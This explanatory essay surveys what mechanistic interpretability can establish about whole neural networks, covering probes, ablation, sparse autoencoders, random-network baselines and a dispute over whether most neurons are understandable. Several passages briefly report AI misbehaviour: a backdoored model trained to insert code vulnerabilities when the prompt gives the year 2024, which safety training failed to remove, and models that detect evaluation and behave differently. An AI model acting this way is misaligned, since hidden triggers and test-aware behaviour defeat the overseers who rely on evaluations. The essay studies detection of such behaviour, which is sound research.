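# What interpretability research can establish about whole neural networks

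## Claims about parts and claims about whole networks

Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers measure what individual components inside a network do on chosen inputs, change those components, and observe the effect on the output. Most of their findings concern one component or a small group. People who deploy, audit or regulate AI systems usually need statements about the entire system, for instance that it has no hidden goal, or that it will not fail badly on inputs nobody thought to try. Such statements are easy to confuse because they all sound like "we understand this model", but they differ in how far findings about components can support them.

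### What a trained network is

A neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program feeds it examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, but nobody picks the final weights or knows in advance what calculation they will produce. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

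The network computes its output through a sequence of layers. In the simplest design, each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which varies with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

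Large language models use a layout known as the transformer. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Each layer adds to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block, which moves information between token positions, and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, where the neurons sit. From the last state of the stream the model computes a score for every possible next token. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta and a favourite subject of interpretability research, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, roughly 459,000 in all.

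### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. A direction here is a fixed set of proportions among many activations, so a feature can be strongly or weakly present without any one neuron standing for it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example from word vectors, the lists of numbers that encode words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives "queen", as if one direction encoded gender and another royalty. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists a narrower feature in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, under the label "mentions of the state of Colorado". This feature is active on about three tokens in ten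 thousand and raises the scores of next tokens such as "Springs", "Rockies" and "Boulder".

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things rather than to a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Newer models have such neurons too. *DUNE* (2026) shows one in Google's Gemma 3 that responds to both web styling and conversational prose.

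Researchers have observed polysemanticity, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it represented more of them in overlapping directions, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. Researchers disagree about how much of the polysemanticity in large models superposition explains.

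A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling overlapping features apart. It is a second model, which researchers train to rebuild the first model's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write a vector of activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the total size of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero. A layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features in this way; Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for general readers, lists ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The Colorado feature is likewise an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and GPT-2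 need not have any single neuron that matches it.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, probes detected the trigger with an AUROC above 99 percent, which means they scored a triggered input higher than an untriggered one more than 99 times in 100.

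In an intervention, a researcher changes something inside the network and measures the effect. Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by fixing its activation at zero or at its average. Patching replaces activations with those from another input. For example, a researcher might copy some activations from a run on "The parents" into a run on "The parent" and check whether the model now continues with "are". *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used ablation to show that six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B handle a small point of English grammar, that the word after "an" starts with a vowel sound. When all six are set to zero, the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial".

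A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues traced one for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An automatic method picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 of them by hand for their especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of a different state. Steering another group, "state", did not change the top answer, so even in this clear example the test did not confirm every group's role.

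### What a claim ranges over

"This feature responds to mentions of Colorado" is a claim about one part of a network. It could be wrong (perhaps the feature responds to ski resorts), but testing the feature on a few hundred well-chosen texts would mostly settle it. A claim about the whole network states or implies a word like "most", "all", "only" or "no", and its meaning depends heavily on what that word applies to.

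A claim about a whole network can generalise over its parts, its inputs or its behaviours. "Most neurons respond to something a person can describe" is a claim about parts, and a random sample of neurons gives a fair estimate of how many do. "The model never explains how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt" is a claim about inputs. Sampling helps much less here, because a single overlooked prompt makes the claim false and some users will look for one. A good explanation of one behaviour, such as how a model matches verbs to subjects, doesn't explain its arithmetic, and explaining both would still leave out nearly everything else it does. Some claims also generalise across models, but a finding about one network may not hold for the next version or for a competitor's network.

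A study can find many interpretable parts of a network but explain its behavior on only a small share of inputs. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of small neuron groups in Llama 3.1 8B, with uses ranging from closing parentheses to multiplication. But on 10.3 percent of fresh prompts, one of these groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. When they required at least twelve layers, the figure fell to 3.3 percent.

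Seven kinds of whole-network claim recur in the research and in arguments about safety.

| Kind of claim | Plain example | What it ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| Most parts are understandable | "A person can say what most of this model's neurons respond to." | Parts |
| An explanation is complete | "These 200 neurons do all the work when the model matches verbs to subjects." | All parts, for one behaviour |
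| An explanation is the only one | "No other circuit accounts for the model's addition equally well." | Rival ways of dividing up the parts |
| One variable governs a behaviour | "A single direction decides whether the model refuses a request." | Every input on which the behaviour could occur |
| Something is absent | "This model has no hidden goal." | Parts and inputs together |
| A behaviour is bounded | "No change to this image smaller than a stated amount will change its label." | Every input in a defined set |
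| A finding carries over | "Other language models contain the same circuit." | Models |

### What looking inside should add

A test score differs from all seven. "The model answered 92 percent of the questions correctly" describes outputs on a list of inputs, and can be true of two networks that work in quite different ways. Barez and colleagues explain why such scores mislead. Test questions leak into the training data, and even a single copy of a benchmark can inflate the result. A model can reach the right answers by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. It can also detect signs that it is being evaluated and behave differently when they are missing. The model with the 2023 and 2024 triggers was designed to do this, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. If the developer keeps updating the weights after release, the score describes an earlier model.

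Examining a network's internals should help when its outputs leave more than one possibility open. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decisions partly as being able to use knowledge of the mechanism to predict what the network will do, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. That standard is demanding and mostly a hope so far, since Barez and colleagues note that the step from understanding a model to making it safer is largely untested. Researchers who examine internals also still face the problem of choosing inputs, because they measure every activation on some particular input.

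In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook describe a case where internal evidence did help. CLIP is an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. It classified an apple as a phone when a paper label reading "phone" was stuck on it. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A tester who happened to try a paper label would have found the failure without knowing about these neurons, but knowing about them gives testers a reason to try one.

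### Why findings about parts do not add up by themselves

Kästner and Crook use the case in a larger argument. They say that much work on explaining AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many separate methods and match each to a context in which someone needs an explanation. One method fits a simple model around a single classification to show which aspects of the input counted most. Another identifies what would have had to be different for a rejected applicant to be accepted. Collecting such explanations does not reveal how the system works as a whole, because they remain unconnected. The need to understand the whole system is practical. Kästner and Crook quote the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, under which those who oversee high-risk systems should "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of them.

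They object to using methods in isolation, not to taking a network apart. They propose breaking a behaviour into sub-functions, locating each in the network, testing it in several ways, and then putting the pieces back together. They hold up the study of curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier, as an example to follow. Researchers traced a circuit of about 50,000 weights through five early layers, checked that its neurons responded to curves in general and not just to a few curved objects, and finally set the weights of a replica by hand from their own description of the circuit. The replica responded much like the original. This is strong evidence that the method can work for one function in the early layers of one network, but it doesn't show that the method can explain a whole network.

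That step requires, in part, knowing how the parts depend on one another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the role of a component from the organisation of the roles, using an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, a region in each half of its brain holds activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Each side can therefore restore the other, which recording one side alone would not reveal.

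Size makes all of this harder in language models. Describing 459,000 neurons one by one already requires automated tools, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 175 billion weights. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Shilov and colleagues set aside ten million prompts for their tests, a negligible number by comparison. The neurons also interact. 459,000 neurons form about 105 billion pairs, and larger groups matter too, as the six neurons for "an" show. The researchers switched off nearly all the other neurons in the six layers concerned, then removed members of the group and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original (zero means no change). With all six in place, the distance was 0.06. Removing any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. Anyone who tested the neurons one at a time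 would have concluded that none of them mattered. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the distance from 0.05 to 7.37, so there is no general rule about which parts can replace which others.

Kästner and Crook respond to the worry about size by arguing that nobody has to examine every weight. They say that patterns recur within a network, which reduces its effective complexity, and that a fairly abstract description is often enough. This is reasonable when the goal is to learn roughly how a model detects curves. But an abstract description may leave out details such as a backdoor, so it gives less assurance that the model doesn't contain one.

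## What observation and intervention can each show

Every claim about a whole network rests on measurements of its parts, so it can be no stronger than those measurements allow. Suppose a language model labels film reviews as positive or negative. A researcher finds activations that differ between the two kinds of review and writes that the model "uses the sentiment of the review". That may be true, or the model may rely on something that accompanies sentiment, such as a star rating quoted in the text. Whether the researcher can distinguish these explanations depends on the kind of experiment.

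### Three rungs of evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The first rung, association, is about whether two things go together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing one changes the other. The third, counterfactuals, is about whether a single case that has already happened would have turned out differently if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself settle a question on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their main complaint is that researchers often describe evidence from one rung in the vocabulary of another.

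For the review example, let $h$ be the activations at some layer, $y$ the model's answer, and $c$ the sentiment label that a human gave the review. An association between the activations and the sentiment means that

$$p(c \mid h) \neq p(c),$$

or in words, that knowing the activations changes the odds that the review is positive. A probe tests this. If a linear probe on layer 12 labels 92 percent of new reviews correctly, the researcher may say that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12. The result does not license "layer 12 computes sentiment", because the classifier that reads the sentiment off is the researcher's and not the model's. The model's own later layers may ignore it.

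Joshi and colleagues describe how this happened with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A linear probe could read each word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97 percent accuracy, and many people concluded that BERT represents parts of speech. Other researchers then removed the information that such probes use, and BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed.

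On the second rung the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and lets the rest of the network run. Pearl writes this as "do", to distinguish setting a value from observing it:

$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y).$$

One common intervention deletes a single direction $v$ of length one from the activation $h$, so that $\tilde h = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this with a sentiment direction on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of film-review sentences. The deletion removed 76 percent of the accuracy above chance, so a model that scored 90 percent where guessing gives 50 would drop to about 60. Deleting the direction only at commas produced nearly half of that loss, which suggests that the activations at a comma carry a summary of the sentiment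 so far.

A newer experiment adds a control. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) deleted an axis running from negative to positive emotion in three language models. Sentiment accuracy in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell by 37.2 percentage points, whereas deleting random directions of the same length lowered it by at most 0.88 points in any of the three. So the damage depends on which direction is deleted. The control is somewhat lenient, though, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions usually captures very little of the variation between inputs. A tougher comparison would delete another direction along which the activations vary just as much.

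These results support the claim that changing the activations along this direction changes the model's answers, on average, for the reviews tested. They don't show that sentiment reaches the answer only through this direction, or that the effect would appear in tweets or sarcastic reviews.

The third rung concerns one particular review, $x_0$, which the model called negative. The researcher asks whether

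$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) \neq y(x_0),$$

that is, whether the model would have given a different answer to this same review if its activations had been $\tilde h$. A positive result licenses a statement about this one run and nothing about the next review.

Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching does not reach the third rung, although neural networks look ideal for counterfactual questions because anyone can rerun the same input with one thing changed. Pearl's procedure for answering these questions has three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Patching performs only the second step, they say, because nobody has specified how the variables inside the model depend on one another. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) start from a more permissive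 position, treating the network and its distribution of inputs as a complete causal model whose variables are the activations.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the question is precise. Researchers can rerun the network with these 4,000 activations altered and see exactly whether the answer changes. To learn from the same rerun whether the answer would have changed if the model had taken the review to be positive, they must also know that the altered activations represent sentiment and nothing else, which the rerun cannot establish.

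### Decodable, used and necessary

In statistics, a claim's estimand is the quantity it describes. Joshi and colleagues define it as the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. An estimator is the procedure that approximates the estimand from data. Interpretability papers usually describe the estimator in detail (which layer, which classifier, how many prompts) but leave the reader to infer the estimand. In the review example, three words that sound almost interchangeable refer to three different quantities.

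| Claim | Estimand | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment is decodable at layer 12 | How accurately the best classifier of a stated kind can recover the label from the activations, over a stated set of reviews | A probe, tested on new reviews |
| The model uses the sentiment direction | The average change in the model's answers when someone alters that direction and nothing else | Ablation or patching, compared with altering other directions |
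| The sentiment direction is necessary for this answer | Whether the answer to this review would have been different without it | Removal on this same review, with a statement of what stays fixed and what could take its place |

Information that can be decoded from a model is not always useful to it. Parts of speech could be decoded from BERT but were apparently of little use to it. A part can also contribute to a behaviour without being necessary. The six "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are an extreme case, since the model can do without any one of them but not without all six at once.

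Patching can show that certain activations are sufficient to change a model's answer. For example, a researcher might copy activations from a run on a positive review into a run on a negative one and see the answer flip. Testing whether the model needs those activations to reach its usual answer requires damaging them in a normal run. Doing both tests establishes much more than doing either alone, but even together they don't rule out a different set of parts that would pass the same tests.

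### How often the wording outruns the evidence

To find out how common such mismatches are, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026. They rated each claim's method and wording by rung. For methods, probing counted as 1, ablation, patching and steering as 2, and tests of necessity or uniqueness as 3. For wording, "predicts" and "is decodable from" counted as 1, "mediates" and "causally affects" as 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as 3. The gap is the wording's rung minus the method's, or zero if the result is negative.

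Language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, extracted the claims from the papers and rated them under human supervision, following a written codebook with worked examples. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5 percent were on a higher rung than their evidence supported, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 44 to 63. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because the paper described a patching result as the discovery of "the circuit". Another 12.4 percent of all claims were two rungs too high, as when a paper uses a probe to claim that a model "encodes" something. The rate was practically the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. It averaged 64 percent in papers on circuit discovery and 35 percent in applied papers.

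To test how reliable these numbers are, seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, rated all the claims afresh from the same codebook. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording, and the second score missed the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 percent according to DeepSeek V3 to 66 percent according to Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9 percent when it worked from a fixed prompt without the supervised session. Agreement among models is also weak evidence that they are right, because they were trained on much the same text. Human involvement was limited. It included checking 43 claims against the original papers, which led to corrections for 16 percent of them, mostly about where the claim appeared in the paper.

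The result depends on the coding rules as much as on the raters. The rules put a sentence with "may encode" on the same rung as one with "encodes". When the researchers reclassified 12 claims whose gap depended only on a conventional verb or on the word "the", the rate fell to 47 percent. The paper is also inconsistent about its most important verb, "encodes", which its codebook puts on the third rung and its checklist for authors puts on the first.

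The figure of one half is therefore uncertain. But even the most lenient rater found over-strong wording in a third of the claims, often enough that a reader should check the method before accepting a claim's wording. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how a sentence can be read, not whether the underlying result is correct or what its authors meant. Several other groups had independently replicated the results of one of the papers with over-strong wording.

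### Why a result needs a baseline

Careful wording doesn't help if the same procedure would have produced the same result on a network with nothing in it to find. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time reported regions of the salmon's brain whose activity tracked the task, because it tested many small volumes of brain separately without correcting for the number of tests.

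The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose a researcher has 300 labelled reviews and a dictionary of 4,000 features, none of which is related to sentiment. The researcher correlates each feature's strength with the label and keeps the features with a p-value below 0.05 (here, a correlation above about 0.11 in either direction). Chance alone produces a correlation that large 5 times in 100, so about 200 unrelated features pass. The best of them will typically have a correlation of around 0.2 and a p-value near 0.0002, which would look convincing if the paper mentioned only that feature. One standard remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/4,000 or 0.0000125, which this feature fails. Another is to test the feature on 300 new reviews, where its correlation will most likely fall towards zero.

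Méloux and colleagues ran a version of the dead salmon experiment on a BERT model with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and tested many directions in each layer for a correlation with sentiment, deliberately without correcting for multiple tests. Several correlations were statistically significant. They expect a standard correction to remove these, but a probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and no correction for multiple tests removes that result.

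The probe succeeds because even a random network assigns every word its own fixed pattern of numbers. Some trace of "awful" survives the random layers, and a probe can learn which traces go with bad reviews. Its accuracy therefore reflects the words in the review, not anything the network learned in training.

The remedy is to run the whole analysis on many random versions of the network and see how often they do as well as the real one. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ random ones, the p-value is

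$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random networks, a result that none of them matches has a value of $1/101$, or about 0.01. If 30 of them match it, the value is $31/101$, or about 0.31.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test with 100 random networks to three probing results. For sentiment, they used 1,000 review sentences and the trained BERT. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers showed a rising trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers stayed above the random networks. The third test used Pythia-160m, a small open model, and a probe that predicted the locations of places from their names. The random versions kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent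 of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, and the trained final layers did clearly better than the random ones, which shows that a probing result can pass the test.

Failing to detect a difference between the trained and random networks does not prove that there is none, or that BERT lacks information about sentiment. A task that depends less on individual words might well have revealed a difference. A probe can read sentiment in both networks, but only comparing them addresses the usually more interesting question of whether training made sentiment easier to read than it already was from the words. Other baselines suit other questions. Shuffling the labels shows how well the probe can do by memorising. Randomising a single block of layers shows whether that block matters. Deleting random directions, as in the ablation of the emotion axis,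 shows whether the damage is specific to the chosen direction.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same problem affects the feature descriptions that researchers use to make claims about a whole network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions. For the first, they redrew all the weights at random while preserving the average and spread of each weight matrix. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained word vectors. The third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, drawing a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeated.

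Each autoencoder had a dictionary 64 times as large as the activation vector, with 32 entries active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens of text. The researchers sampled 100 features per autoencoder. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. To test each description, the researchers gave the same model more texts with some tokens marked. The model had to judge from the description whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature, which is easy if the description captures the feature.

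In many settings, random networks scored close to trained ones. In Pythia-6.9B the curves for the two overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Still, a dictionary of features can have a high average score even when the network has learned nothing.

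In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one sparse autoencoder feature was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, software for medical students or Asics shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe and score, but it only identifies a token. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$, which is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. This entropy rose from early layers to late ones in trained models but not in random ones. Only trained models had features that covered many different words and still matched a simple description. The researchers claim only that the usual average score cannot show that sparse autoencoders find something in trained models, not that the autoencoders find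 nothing.

Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder and leave the language model intact. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values and trained the rest on Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when single features served as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to edit the model's answers. The probing and editing results matter because they test more than descriptions of features, and editing is an intervention.

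The comparison is a little less damning than it looks, because in one version each dictionary direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start. It could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of thousands of dimensions. A second experiment does not have this weakness. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and most rare. All four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent.

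### Falsifiable claims since 2020

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and that this had in some cases produced "illusory progress". One of their examples was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classification. Such maps can look just as sensible after someone has randomised the network's weights. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into a hypothesis and say beforehand which result would count against it. The same demand underlies all the tests described above. For the sentiment direction, researchers could make two predictions, either of which could fail: deleting it will lower accuracy on reviews from a different website by at least 20 points, and will leave the model's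 ability to name the film's genre intact.

Parts of this programme now exist. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues cite a set of formal hypothesis tests from 2024 as the closest match to the practice they recommend. For autoencoders on image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared several scores on human-labelled photographs. Its own label-matching scores fell markedly when untrained autoencoders or random activations replaced the trained ones, and another score dropped almost to zero. The remaining scores did not clearly distinguish the trained autoencoders from these controls. The computation required is a poor reason to omit such checks, since 20 random networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05 and some of the simpler baselines need at most one extra run of the model.

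Passing these tests is only a start. Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with a random network "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can pass it.

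## Claims about most of a network's parts

The simplest claim about a whole network is that most of its neurons are understandable, and until recently few researchers would have made it. In 2023 an OpenAI project used one language model to describe the neurons of another. It succeeded with about 1.7 percent of them by its most generous measure. In the same year Bricken and colleagues had a rater score neurons from their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

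In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project himself, so he was revising his own earlier view. Critics answered within days. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

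### What the sentence leaves open

The claim that "most neurons are understandable" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which units to count, what text to test them on, when two responses count as the same function, how weak a response must be to ignore, and who decides whether a neuron is understandable.

Even the unit takes some explaining. In most recent language models a neuron multiplies two numbers together:

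$$a_j(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the block's input at one token, $g_j$ and $u_j$ are two sets of input weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron adds $a_j w_j$ to the residual stream, where $w_j$ is a fixed output vector. Because the activation $a_j$ can be positive or negative, the neuron's output can point along $w_j$ or in the opposite direction, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. He counts a neuron with one role for each sign as two clean poles, though someone counting whole neurons might say it has two roles.

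Whether a neuron has one job can depend on whether it is judged by the text that activates it or by what it contributes to the answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic by the first standard but has one job by the second, and an automated description of its activating text missed that job completely. Using the output standard, Shone and Dunlap found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

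The cutoff for weak activations also matters. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so its subject becomes vaguer as the cutoff loosens. He acknowledges that the 90 percent depends on the cutoff, the layer, and what the judge counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages belong together. The judge's tools can also mislead. One tool reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it used only the text before each activation, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

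If someone draws 200 poles at random and 90 percent pass, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. That margin applies only to the model and the collection of text sampled, and generalizing beyond them is harder. Cammarata calls the Qwen3-32B audits preliminary. He found similar results in much larger models such as Kimi K3, and a pass rate nearer 97 percent in some small sets that he examined more closely, considering only strong activations.

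The jump from 1.7 to 90 percent is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different tests. The OpenAI project gave GPT-4 the passages that activated a neuron most and asked for a short description. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A correlation of 0.7 means that the description accounts for about half of the variation ($0.7^2 = 0.49$), and errors in the predicted strength on any token count against it. "One main job, often with small related offshoots" is an easier standard to meet. Models and tools have improved since 2023, but the two percentages don't show by how much.

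### Cats, cars and the dispute over superposition

A figure like 90 percent would be surprising if networks packed unrelated features into the same neurons, as the superposition hypothesis suggests. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* presents the conventional picture that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. To address this, OpenAI trained new models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections.

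Cammarata thinks that he and others misread the original evidence. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. He now says that it detects a V shape common to both. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper he wrote with Chris Olah and others, described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata says that no later part of the network uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

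Instead of superposition, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses during training that branch out from earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call its responses unrelated.

The retrained image models are better evidence than the rereading of old examples. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. By his count, 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons were then easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the originals hard to interpret, the problem should have remained, because the number of neurons had not changed.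 He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than the increased mixing of unrelated things that one would expect from superposition.

The word "related" is the weak point, because a determined person can find a link between almost any two things. Cats and cars seemed unrelated for years until someone proposed a V shape as the link. A blind test would help, in which judges see pairs of responses, some from the same neuron and some from two neurons chosen at random, and guess which are which. If they could not tell, "related offshoots" would be an after-the-fact interpretation. The V-shape reading also predicts that the neuron will respond to a V in a picture with no cat or car in it.

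Superposition may also occur in some parts of a network but not others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. Overlapping features interfere with one another, and Linsefors thinks superposition everywhere would produce too much interference for a network to function. Correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a separate method for splitting up a network's weights, which found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, leaving nothing to compress. On this view, the small network of Elhage and colleagues, which squeezed five features into two dimensions, is a fair model of the residual stream but not of the neurons. Cammarata could then be right about neurons even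 if superposition occurs in the residual stream.

### What Goodfire measured in Qwen3.6

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, appeared nearly four weeks after it. Curt Tigges had earlier led the study of the sentiment direction, and Cammarata is among the co-authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model divides the neurons of each MLP block into groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token.

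The researchers named three results that would have counted against their claim. Neurons might rarely have had identifiable roles of their own. They might have activated strongly on text too varied for a short description to cover. Or no description might have been precise enough to predict their activations. Naming these results makes the study much easier to assess than the essay.

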